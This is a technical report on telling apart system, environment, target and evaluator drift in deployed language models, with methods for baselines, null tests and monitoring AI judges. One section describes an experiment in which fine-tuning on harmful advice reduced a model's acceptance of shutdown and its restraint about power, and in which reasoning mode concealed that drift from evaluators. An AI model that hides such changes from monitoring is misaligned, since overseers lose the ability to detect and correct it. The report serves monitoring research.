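# System, environment, target and evaluator drift in AI: how to tell them apart and what to do about each

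## The four kinds of drift and the borders between them

In machine learning, drift is change over time that makes a deployed system's past results a poor guide to its present ones. The term comes from work on statistical predictors, such as spam filters, that learn from old data and are then used on new data that no longer resembles it. Large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language) are now used in customer service, coding and medicine, and people also say "drift" when a provider updates a model without notice, when an assistant stops following its instructions, or when a human rater grows stricter. The terminology was inconsistent even before these uses appeared. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, complained that researchers kept reinventing the same methods under different names. Rao,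 Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST, still found the common terminology "nascent".

When an AI system seems to be getting worse, or moving away from its purpose, any of four things may have changed:

- *System drift* is a change in the AI system itself: its weights (the learned numbers inside the model), memory, instructions, tools, settings or serving software.
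- *Environment drift* is a change in the situations the system meets, or in how the world responds to its actions.
- *Target drift* is a change in what the principals want the system to do. The principals are the people or bodies whose wishes the system should serve.
- *Evaluator drift* is a change in the verdict that the same behaviour receives, without a matching change in what the principals want. The evaluator is whatever turns behaviour into a verdict: a human rater, a rubric, a benchmark, a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings), or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores the outputs of another system.

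### One falling score, four stories

Suppose an online retailer has a customer-support assistant that runs on a language model rented from an outside provider. After each conversation, an AI judge scores the transcript from 0 to 1 using a rubric the retailer wrote. The mean score is 0.82 in January. By July it is 0.71, and customers and the retailer's support managers are complaining that the assistant has got worse.

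Perhaps the assistant itself changed because the provider updated the model in March without renaming it or telling anyone. Replies became vaguer, and the assistant began to refuse questions about shipping batteries that it used to answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers change weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an unchanged address, which exposes the customer's software to new refusals or broken output formats. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", where the same model is served through different infrastructure, filters or default settings, from "product drift", where the provider removes or replaces the model behind the name. Both are system drift, though the retailer would have trouble telling which had happened.

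Another possibility is environment drift, where the assistant stays the same but its work gets harder. Suppose a courier firm went out of business in May. In January, most customers wanted to change a delivery address or reset a password, but by June half of them were writing about missing parcels. The assistant handles each type of question as well as it did in January, but its mean score falls because it now gets more of the questions it was always bad at.

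In a third version, the retailer's management is happy for the assistant to refund damaged items on request until April, when it decides that the assistant should offer a replacement first. Nobody tells the assistant or the judge. The assistant keeps giving refunds, the judge keeps approving them under its January rubric, and the managers are furious. This is target drift, which explains the complaints but none of the fall in the score.

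Finally, the judge may have changed. A colleague may have tidied up its scoring prompt and added a line asking it to be strict, in which case the January transcripts would also score lower today. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had an AI judge re-score 1,498 assistant answers under a stricter prompt, which told it to keep the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when unsure. On a scale from 0 to 1, mean helpfulness fell by 0.152 and mean correctness by 0.120. On a second set, of summaries, the overall score fell by 0.230. The retailer's drop of 0.11 is smaller than any of these, so one edited prompt could account for all of it.

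Human judges' standards can also drift without anyone deliberately changing them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models with fixed versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

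All four explanations can be true in the same six months. Working out how much each contributed to the 0.11 then requires saved copies of the old system, conversations and judge.

### Notation

Some notation makes it easier to see what the score can and cannot register. Let t be the date. S_t is the system as it stands on that date, and E_t is the distribution of situations it meets. A single situation x covers more than the customer's opening message: it includes the state of the order, and how the customer and the outside tools would respond to whatever the assistant does next. S_t(x) is everything the system does in that situation. V_t is the evaluator, which takes a situation and the behaviour in it and returns a number. The recorded score is

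M_t = the average, over x drawn from E_t, of V_t(x, S_t(x)).

U_t stands for what the principals want, written as the number they would give the same behaviour if they looked at it carefully themselves. What matters to them is then

W_t = the average, over x drawn from E_t, of U_t(x, S_t(x)).

System drift is a change in S_t, environment drift is a change in E_t, and target drift is a change in U_t. Evaluator drift is a change in V_t that U_t does not justify.

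The formula for M_t does not include U_t. Suppose that one conversation in ten ends in a refund for a damaged item, that the judge scores those conversations 0.9 on average, and that until April the principals agreed with the judge about everything. In April they decide that an immediate refund deserves only 0.2. W_t drops by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.07, from 0.82 to 0.75, but M_t stays at 0.82 as long as the other three terms don't change.

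So a fall in M_t too large to be chance means that the system, the environment or the evaluator moved. A flat M_t is only weak evidence against drift, because the target may have moved or two changes may have cancelled. Chatbot Arena is a large-scale example of cancelling. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from the site's August 2024 contests would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" took 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, because voters became harder to please as the models improved.

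U_t is an idealisation, and the most problematic of the four terms. A log can record the system's settings and a database can hold the conversations, but what the principals want exists only in what they say and do. The retailer's managers and its customers may also want different things.

### Where the borders run

Many real changes fall between two of the four definitions. Most of them can be assigned to whatever would have to return to its old state for the change to disappear. This starts as a thought experiment, but if someone kept the old state, the classification can be tested by restoring it.

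Some assistants keep notes about a customer from one conversation to the next, and six months of notes can change the answers while the weights stay the same. Restoring the earlier notes would bring back the earlier answers, so stored memory is part of the system. So is the context window, the text a model has in front of it when it writes its next reply. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which recent models kept to the goal in their instructions even under pressure to abandon it. When the researchers filled the context with the record of a weaker model that had drifted from the goal, the recent models often drifted too. Clearing that record from the context would undo the effect.

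Whether a change counts as system drift can depend on the timescale. *Drift No More?* (2025) studies "context drift", in which a model's replies move away from the user's original instructions as a conversation goes on, and argues that the divergence tends to level off. Over the turns of one conversation, this is system drift, because the system at turn 30 carries context that it did not have at turn 1. Over months, however, an assistant that has always got muddled by turn 30 hasn't changed. If the mean score falls because July's customers hold longer conversations than January's, that is environment drift, because the conversations would have to get shorter again to restore the score. This is true even though every failed transcript shows the assistant departing from the user's instructions.

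Tools also fall on both sides of the border. The set of tools the assistant has and its instructions for using them are part of the system, while what an outside tool or website returns is part of the environment. If the courier redesigns its tracking page and the assistant starts misreading delivery dates, restoring the January assistant would not help, because it would misread the new page as well. There is a similar, well-documented case in medicine. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, describes an AI system for breast-cancer screening that began to recall three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machine. The update changed the images the AI model received, but the model itself stayed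 the same.

That example also shows that the rule needs a clear boundary around the system. A hospital that bought the scanner and the AI model as one product could fairly say that the product had changed. The retailer must likewise decide whether the help articles its assistant searches before answering are part of the system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists updates to such a collection, along with provider releases and edited prompts, among the changes that can alter behaviour with no visible change in the host application's code. A sensible convention is to treat a collection that the operator loads and maintains as part of the system, and a page that somebody else maintains as outside it. A different boundary would also work, but the teams need to agree on it before the score falls, because afterwards each has a reason to prefer the one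 that places the fault elsewhere.

Users who ask different things are easy to confuse with users who want different answers, because both send new kinds of messages. To tell them apart, we can check whether the principals would still be content with the answer the system gave to a question in January. If they would, and the only problem is that fewer people now ask that question, the environment has drifted. If the same question now calls for a different answer, the target has drifted.

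A user can change the target halfway through a conversation, and this change needs a different name from the system's handling of it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, use "intent drift" for the failure in which requests the user has withdrawn continue to affect the answer. They turned tasks with checkable solutions into dialogues in which the user revises the request. Across 627 cases, the mean task score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more superseded material. The user's change of mind is a change in U_t, while the failure to account for it is a weakness the system may have had since launch. *Inherited Goal Drift* uses "goal drift" for an agent departing from instructions that nobody has changed, although the term sounds like a change in what somebody wants.

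Suppose, finally, that the retailer notices its managers' anger, rewrites the rubric to mark down immediate refunds, and sees the score drop the next morning. By the rule, the change belongs to the evaluator, since the old rubric would restore the old score. But V_t changed because U_t had changed, and the new scores match the principals' wishes better than the old ones did. This is an authorised update, and calling it evaluator drift would lead someone to try to repair a rubric that the retailer had just fixed. Evaluator drift requires a change in V_t that wasn't caused by a change in U_t. The distinction is harder to draw when the evaluators are also the users. Chen and colleagues warn against removing all of the growing harshness from the scores, because users' needs may have risen. The score alone can't show whether a stricter verdict reflects a changed standard or a changed wish, so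 the principals have to settle that question.

### When the evaluator stands still

Before the retailer rewrote its rubric, the judge had a different problem. It was a *stale evaluator*, one that has stayed the same although the target has moved. Some writers call this evaluator drift, or judge drift, which is reasonable because the judge's agreement with its owners has drifted. But a stale evaluator needs the opposite treatment from one that has itself changed.

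If a judge has drifted, the retailer wants the old judge back, or at least a correction that converts new scores into old ones. Either requires a *frozen reference*, which is anything deliberately kept unchanged so that changes elsewhere can be detected by comparison. If the judge is stale, it hasn't changed, and pinning it to its January version only preserves what the principals wanted in January. The retailer has to find out what they want now and rewrite the rubric to match. A team that mistakes drift for staleness will write the judge's accidental strictness into its official standard, while one that makes the opposite mistake will look for a change in the judge, find none, and conclude that the scores are sound.

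Two papers from 2026 use "judge drift" in opposite senses. Li uses it to mean that the judge's behaviour changed because of a new version or a new scoring prompt. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use it to mean that a judge loses agreement with the evaluation policy its human owners intend, and they state explicitly that the judge itself need not change. Their remedy is to keep revising the judge's prompt as new human feedback comes in.

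Their definition is broader than staleness, because the loss of agreement can come from new application policies, new user behaviour or a new mix of cases. Only a new policy changes U_t. With a new mix, the judge and the principals disagree about the same cases as before, but those cases have become more common. Suppose a judge has always been too generous about lost parcels. If lost parcels go from one conversation in twenty to one in two, they contribute ten times as much to its average error, even though neither the judge nor anyone's wishes have changed. By the border rule this is environment drift. Kleinkop and colleagues tested this kind of drift by feeding judges streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations and shifting the distribution of human scores, with the human ratings of each turn fixed in advance. Revising the prompt could restore agreement after the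 shift, though no single method or schedule was best throughout. The recovery they measured is probably optimistic, because the judges received clean human ratings at every step, whereas real customer feedback is sparse, late and noisy. We can also learn little from the experiment about a judge whose owners have changed their minds, because the human ratings stayed fixed.

### What the older terms mean here

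Anyone who reads about monitoring will meet "data drift", "covariate shift" and "concept drift" long before any of the four names above. These terms describe a predictor that receives an input X and guesses a label y: a filter receives a message and guesses whether it is spam. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines concept drift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which splits into two factors:

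p(X, y) = p(X) × p(y|X).

The factor p(X) gives the frequency of each input, and p(y|X) gives the probability that each label is correct for a given input.

A change in p(X) goes by many names. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists "virtual drift" and "data drift". *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" and gives the example of a business whose customer demographics slowly change. "Covariate shift" usually also means that p(y|X) stays the same. In this report's terms, all of these are environment drift.

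A change in p(y|X) is called "real" concept drift, though many writers drop the "real". It doesn't correspond to just one of the four kinds of drift, because the right label depends both on how the world is and on what somebody wants. Gama and colleagues give the example of a reader who is looking for a flat and uses a filter to find relevant property news. Articles about ordinary houses are relevant, and articles about holiday homes are not. If a new editor changes the site's writing style, or a crisis produces more articles about houses, the input changes but the reader's interests stay the same. When the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the same articles swap labels. Gama and colleagues call this real concept drift, and it is clearly target drift because the reader now wants something different.

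In January, when a customer told the retailer "tracking says delivered, but I have nothing", a neighbour nearly always had the parcel. In June, after the courier's collapse, the same message means that the parcel is in a locked depot. The retailer still wants a true answer about where the parcel is. As with the house-buyer's filter, p(y|X) has changed, but here the change came from the environment. A detector that monitors inputs and labels cannot tell the two cases apart, although they need different responses. The retailer needs fresh information about parcels, whereas the house-buyer's filter needs information about the holiday.

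The medical review by Rotalinti and colleagues lists several different kinds of change as causes of concept drift. They include revised diagnostic criteria (a target change, if doctors now want the system to find something different), a manufacturer moving the threshold at which its model raises an alarm (a deliberate change to the system), and inconsistent labelling by annotators (an evaluator problem). The review also uses "target drift" for a change in p(y), the overall frequency of each outcome, as when a pandemic makes pneumonia more common, which is unrelated to what anyone wants from the system. It classifies the arrival of COVID-19 vaccines, which disrupted diagnostic models that had no input for vaccination, as covariate drift. But without that input, the same symptoms would point to different diagnoses, which looks more like a change in p(y|X).

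System drift and evaluator drift hardly appear in the classical account. In the learning loop that Gama and colleagues describe, the model makes a prediction, receives the true label some time later, and updates itself. The model changes only when its owner lets it learn, and the label is assumed to be correct. The loop therefore doesn't cover a rented model that changes overnight or a labeller who gets stricter.

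| Term in the literature | What it means there | Kind of drift here |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift, virtual drift, covariate drift | The mix of inputs changes | Environment |
| Real concept drift | The right label for the same input changes | Environment or target, sometimes evaluator |
| "Target drift" in medical statistics | The frequency of outcomes changes | Environment if the outcomes really changed; target or evaluator if only the labelling did |
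| Version drift, product drift, behavioural drift | A provider changes a model behind a stable name | System |
| Goal drift, context drift | A model departs from its instructions as its context fills | System, on a clock that counts turns |
| Intent drift | Withdrawn requests still shape the answer | A target change that the system fails to follow |
| Judge drift, as Li uses it | The judge scores the same items differently | Evaluator |
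| Judge drift, as Kleinkop and colleagues use it | A fixed judge loses agreement with its owners | Target (a stale evaluator) or environment |

### Noise and deliberate releases

Some reported drift is just random variation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one system can behave in a range of ways under identical conditions, as Rao and colleagues point out. M_t is also an average over a finite sample. Suppose individual conversation scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the retailer scores 400 conversations a month, the difference between two monthly means has a standard error of about 0.02, and a fall of 0.11 is very unlikely to be chance. With 30 conversations a month, the standard error is about 0.08, and the same fall may be chance.

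A *null test*, which compares an unchanged thing with itself, measures this directly. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used one in the weeks before the US midterm elections. The study had chatbots score the same list of items day after day, and measured pure randomness by the difference between two answers to an identical prompt on the same day. Differences between one day and the next were larger for every model. A day's news is unlikely to explain this, and the study attributes the extra difference mostly to its own procedure, which changed the order of the items in the prompt. The average gap between Mistral's scores for presidential actions on different days also rose from 0.67 points to about 1.0 as the days grew further apart, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month. Of the three effects,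 only this last one is drift in the model. Without the same-day comparison and a record of the item order, all three would have looked like drift in the models.

A deliberate release also differs from drift. It changes S_t just as a silent update does, but somebody chose, dated and tested it, so there is nothing to detect. *Test Before You Deploy* contrasts the ordinary software supply chain, where a company explicitly adopts each new version of a component, with hosted language models, whose behaviour can change with no new version number. The same change can therefore be a release to one company and drift to another, as the March update was to the provider and the retailer. The retailer's own releases can also cause drift. If its engineers shorten the assistant's instructions to save money and the assistant also stops asking for order numbers, they authorised the shorter instructions but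 still have to detect the missing order numbers.

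## What to freeze, record and calibrate before deployment

As before, S, E and V stand for the system, the environment and the evaluator. The retailer's mean score was M(S₀, E₀, V₀) = 0.82 in January and M(S₁, E₁, V₁) = 0.71 in July. We can't separate the three causes using only these two means. We also need mixed scores, which combine components from January and July. For example, if July's judge re-scores January's transcripts and the mean, M(S₀, E₀, V₁), is 0.74, the change of judge accounts for a drop of 0.08 on January's work.

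Every such mixture requires something from January that still works. By July the provider may have withdrawn the old model, and a colleague may have overwritten the old scoring prompt. The retailer can't rebuild either from memory, so it has to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong. It also has to record what the principals want separately, because neither mean shows this.

### Five things to keep

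1. A runnable snapshot of the system, with its memory, instructions, tools and settings. This makes system drift testable, because the old assistant can answer July's questions next to the new one. Without it, the retailer can still compare new answers to old questions with the stored ones, but it can't restore one part at a time to find the fault.
2. A stored set of inputs and full transcripts. The inputs show whether customers now ask different things, which is environment drift, and the new assistant can answer them again. The transcripts let a new judge score old behaviour. Without them, a harder month looks the same as a worse assistant.
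3. Anchors, which are frozen items with fixed human labels. These make evaluator drift testable against a human verdict. Without the labels, the retailer can see that two versions of the judge disagree, but not which one is closer to what people thought.
4. The judge's exact version and scoring prompt. With these, the retailer can score July's transcripts by January's standard. Without them, it can measure how the judge changed on old transcripts, but has to guess whether the same correction fits new ones.
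5. A dated, written statement of what the principals want. This makes target drift testable. Without it, nobody can show in July whether the managers changed their minds about refunds in April or had wanted replacements all along.

The snapshot is the hardest of these to get, because a customer who rents a model can't copy its weights. The retailer can ask for a dated version, save everything it controls around the model, and collect many of the model's January answers before the provider retires that version. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of ten governments and regional bodies that test AI, lists what to record: the model version, the provider, the exact version of the testing code, the prompt templates and the settings. The provider's name matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision.

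Even a perfect snapshot won't reproduce its old text word for word. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran one unmodified model on two machines with random word choice switched off. The outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens (word fragments) because the machines added and rounded numbers in a different order. A changed sentence is therefore poor evidence that the system has changed, so the retailer should compare the scores of many answers instead.

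The stored inputs should include a random sample of January's conversations, since a collection of memorable failures is a poor guide to an ordinary month. Each conversation needs the state of the order and whatever the tools returned. Some questions will have answers that go out of date. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, gives the example of asking who is prime minister. The retailer's equivalent is "what is the last posting day for Christmas?" Unless someone marks such items, a correct new answer will look like a mistake.

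The retailer should save the judge's exact prompt, not a description of it. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges rate 141 answers from a safety benchmark under several wordings of the same instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but another 12.4% arose because the effect of wording differed between judges. Messing's wordings all kept the same standard, while Li's edited prompt did not, so the two results don't conflict. Scoring more conversations doesn't reduce error from the choice of judge and wording. The usual standard errors ignore this error, and in Messing's safety and political examples they were 53 to 70% too small.

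The statement of what the principals want needs to be separate from the rubric, because the rubric may already be out of date. The statement works best when it includes a few decided cases, such as "refund at once if the customer sends a photo of the damaged item", along with a date and the name of whoever agreed to the statement.

### Checking the instrument

These references let the retailer make a comparison, but it still doesn't know how small a change the comparison would reveal. Kaplan treats a test with an AI judge like a laboratory scale, which has to read zero when nothing has changed and register a known weight when somebody adds one. He first designed these checks to find out whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make its answers worse, then adapted them to drift in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

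For a null test, the retailer asks the same assistant the same frozen questions twice and has the same judge score both sets of answers. The true difference is zero however harsh the judge is, so the spread of the measured differences shows how large a later difference must be to stand out from noise. In Kaplan's first study, two runs of an unmodified model on 220 prompts differed by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval that included zero. Having the judge score some answers twice isolates the judge's share of the noise, which was only 8% of the variance in a comparison.

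The same study included a second null test to catch faults in the testing software. Kaplan ran the model with speculative decoding, a speed-up technique in which a smaller model proposes words and the full model accepts or rejects them by a rule that provably leaves the output distribution unchanged. If two ordinary runs agree and this one differs, the fault is in the code. The check exposed two bugs during development. The retailer could run a similar check by replaying a week's conversations through its test software during that same week. If the replayed scores differ from the live ones by more than noise, the replay is faulty and would have shown drift in July even if nothing had changed.

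A judge that gave every answer the same mark would pass a null test, so the retailer also needs *known doses*, which are deliberate changes of known strength. It might remove the returns policy from the assistant's instructions in a tenth of the test conversations, then in a quarter, and see when the score changes. It can also make the judge's prompt stricter to imitate evaluator drift, and add questions about lost parcels to imitate environment drift.

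The response to a dose may not be the same under other conditions. In his first study, Kaplan reused two computational shortcuts that had earlier lowered scores by 0.59 and 1.05 points. The test ranked them correctly, but the losses were about twice as large as he had predicted. He attributes the difference to random word choice, which the earlier runs did not use, and to a new set of multi-step problems.

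The *smallest detectable change* is the smallest true change that a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors. A measured change must reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, but the test would miss a true change of that size half the time. Adding 0.84 standard errors raises the detection rate to 80%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent questions, so halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

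When a test finds no significant drift, it helps to report an equivalence bound, which states how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan uses the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. "Any drift is probably under 3 points" is more useful to managers than "no significant drift", which may only mean that the test was too small.

### How many questions?

Suppose the retailer wants to be able to detect a fall of 0.05. If it scores separate samples of conversations from the two periods, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 as before, then each period needs

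n = 2.8² × (0.3² + 0.3²) / 0.05² ≈ 565 conversations.

Putting the same frozen questions to both versions is cheaper, because it removes the differences in difficulty between one sample and another. Suppose the null test shows that two scores for the same question differ with a standard deviation of 0.25. The retailer then needs

n = 2.8² × 0.25² / 0.05² = 196 questions.

That is a minimum, because a real change usually harms some questions more than others, which adds variation that doesn't appear in a null test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a fuller formula with a separate term for this variation. If questions are scarce, the assistant can answer each one several times. In one of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. For a coding benchmark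 of 164 questions, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to be told apart from separate samples. Comparing them question by question and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

Now suppose the retailer has only 33 questions and asks a language model to write six versions of each. That makes 198 prompts, which looks like enough. But if the assistant doesn't know the rule about opened boxes, it will probably fail all six versions of the question about opened boxes, and those six failures are close to being one observation. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect,

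1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. With six versions and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 3, so the 198 prompts are worth 66 independent ones. The smallest detectable change becomes 0.086, and the retailer would catch a fall of 0.05 only a little more than a third of the time. To catch it four times in five, it needs 588 prompts, built from 98 different questions.

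A design effect of 3 is realistic, since it is the largest Kaplan measured among paraphrases in the drift study. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The usual remedy is to calculate intervals by resampling whole questions with all their versions, which software such as *evalci* (2026) does automatically.

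### Drift of known strength in two open models

Kaplan's drift study applied these checks to two openly available models. Qwen3.5-9B can work through a problem in writing before it replies, and Kaplan tested it with this reasoning switched on and off. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no such phase and always answers directly. The study measured what Kaplan calls disposition, meaning a model's stable tendencies (such as refusing dangerous requests) rather than its skill.

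The questions came in three sets. Thirty questions about self-interest tested whether the model would turn down money, access or influence that its task didn't require. Another thirty tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these sixty had six paraphrases. The third set was 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without paraphrases. A separate language model classified every reply as aligned or not, counting hedged answers as not aligned.

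Kaplan chose the first two batteries after a trial run over seven kinds of disposition. In that trial, training on harmful advice changed the overall score by no more than noise, while self-interest fell by about 18 points. A baseline that stored only the overall score would have missed this change. Selecting the measures that moved most tends to exaggerate the effect, so he wrote new questions for the main study, where the same comparison showed a 12-point fall.

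Kaplan created the doses by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on 6,000 medical questions. At a dose of zero, every answer was sound. At higher doses, subtly harmful answers to the same questions replaced 1% to 100% of the sound ones, while the amount of training stayed the same. He compared each model trained on a mixture with the version trained only on sound advice, because even that training has side effects. With reasoning switched off, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on sound advice alone, although Kaplan hadn't planned that comparison in advance. A company that fine-tunes its own model needs the same kind of control, or it will blame the content of its data for a change that any fine-tuning would have caused.

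In the null test, each of 40 configurations answered every question twice. Self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points between the two runs, in either direction, and the average signed difference was 0.6 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 configurations, the number expected by chance. The smallest detectable drift in self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. On the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 points.

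The table gives the change in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, relative to training on sound advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

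With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable drift for training mixtures up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights drifted steadily as the harmful share rose, though the fall at 25% is within the noise. Answers to new medical questions followed the same pattern. After training on the three-quarters mixture, Qwen gave harmful advice on 2% of these questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

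Kaplan also measured the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the reading associated with seeking power had moved 71% of the way to its level after fully harmful training. This supports the view that the training had changed the model and that reasoning kept the change out of its answers. But training on sound advice alone had moved the reading about twice as far as the further shift from fully harmful answers, so the reading can't show by itself that a change is harmful.

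At 75% harmful, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, cutting it from 21 points to 5. One explanation is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Another is that reasoning allows the original safety training to take effect again. Reasoning also pushes every version's score towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences, but a gap of 30 points is too large for that to be the only cause.

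The evidence comes from one author's tests on two small models, in which he induced drift by fine-tuning. He did only one training run for most doses, and he did not test a provider's silent update or a model that conceals drift on purpose. The point at which drift shows up, somewhere between 75% and 90%, could be quite different in a larger model or on another subject. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a test in one setting can miss a change that is visible in another.

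### Settings belong to the baseline

With reasoning on, Kaplan could bound the drift at 75% harmful to within 3 points. That bound described the answers in that setting, and a team that applied it to the model in every setting would have been badly misled. NAAIMES already asks evaluators to report reasoning effort with their results. To check for drift, the retailer should also run its frozen questions in any setting it might adopt later, including the cheap ones.

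Suppose the retailer fine-tunes its assistant on a batch of poor transcripts in March. The training does damage that shows only with reasoning off, so the score doesn't fall until May, when the retailer switches reasoning off to save money. People will look for a cause in May, especially because switching reasoning back on would restore the score. The retailer can trace the damage to March if it ran its frozen questions with reasoning off both before and after the training.

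The retailer should also record which server runs each test and what its software does with unfinished replies. The unmodified Qwen's results differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect, so old and new versions should run on the same server where possible. In his main experiments, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again when Qwen ran out of tokens before answering. A later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the drift, because the drift seemed to be greater in the longest deliberations.

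## Checking whether an automated judge or benchmark has changed

The retailer should check its judge before it checks the assistant or the customers, because the tests for those use the judge's scores. Suppose again that July's judge scores January's transcripts 0.08 lower than January's judge did. If the retailer compares the old assistant's stored scores with July's scores for the new assistant, it will see a drop of 0.08 even if the two assistants are identical. Scoring both sets of answers with July's judge removes that error, but only if July's judge can still tell a good answer from a bad one.

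This check also requires fewer resources than the others. It uses only the stored transcripts and the current judge, so you don't need a working copy of the old assistant or any new conversations. If the new scores for the same transcripts differ from the old ones by more than the null test allows, the evaluator has changed.

### How an automated evaluator changes

An AI judge is a model plus a scoring prompt, and either can change. The provider may update the model, or retire it and force the retailer to choose another. Someone may also edit the prompt, which can affect scores even if the edit doesn't mention standards. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of several judges score machine-learning research proposals. When they added background facts irrelevant to the proposal, the gap between the old and new Qwen judges shrank from 0.32 standard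 deviations to 0.15.

A benchmark has more parts that can change. Its publisher may correct or remove questions, or change how passes and failures are combined into an overall score. It also has a test harness, the software that gives the model each question, limits its time and tools, and reads its answer. AI judges need a harness too. When Zhang and Yang tested their judges on computer code, the older Qwen model hit the length limit in 29 of 144 replies. They excluded those replies, but a harness that counted them as zeros would have made the judge look harsh when its replies were only too long.

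Under the border rule, a harness is part of the evaluator only if it exists for testing. The software that connects the retailer's assistant to its order database is in daily use, so it is part of the system.

A judge can change without a new version name, but a different result isn't enough to show that it has. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied agents that adapt to a judge's verdicts. With a dated version of GPT-4o as the judge, all eight runs in May showed a strong effect, and all eight in June showed exactly zero effect. Liu attributes the difference to an unannounced update to the model. But on 27 June, five more runs under the same version name showed the strong effect again. Liu had accessed the model through an intermediary company and used a different one for these last runs, so the intermediary or a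 faulty connection could also explain the zeros.

### Telling a changed judge from a worse system

Re-scoring old transcripts works well when someone already suspects the judge. Li's method runs two alarms side by side to catch a change while scores are still coming in and to find out whether the judge or the system caused it.

The main alarm monitors the quality of ordinary answers. A cheap judge scores all of them, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random 30%. The alarm goes off if quality on any topic seems to have fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level, which can happen because the assistant got worse or because a judge got stricter.

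The anchor alarm monitors only the strong judge. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 human-scored answers as anchors. After every fifth ordinary answer, the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor, and the software records the judge's score minus the human score. The judge may always have been a little more generous than people are, so the alarm tracks whether this gap moves away from its starting average, not how large it is. Because the anchors and their human scores are frozen, only a change in the judge can move the gap, whatever happens to the assistant or its customers.

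One anchor score is too noisy to show a change, so the method needs a rule for when many small movements add up to one. Li describes the usual practice as running a z-test each time a new score arrives, to check whether the average gap in recent scores differs from the starting gap by more than chance would allow. But a 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. At that rate, twelve independent monthly tests would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years, and each of Li's streams contained 240 anchor scores. When nothing had changed, the repeated z-test still raised an alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant answers and 67% of the streams of summaries.

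Li uses a betting scheme instead. Imagine a gambler who starts with one pound and bets, before each anchor score, that the gap will be lower than its starting average. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ × (q − g),

where q is the starting average, g is the new gap, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. To keep the numbers between 0 and 1, both gaps are written as (judge − human + 1) / 2. Suppose January's judge scored the anchors 0.02 higher than people did on average, so that q = 0.51, and let λ = 1. If the judge now scores an anchor 0.20 below its human label, then g = 0.40 and the money grows by a factor of 1.11. If it scores the next one 0.10 above its label, then g = 0.55 and the factor is 0.96. A second gambler bets that the gap will rise.

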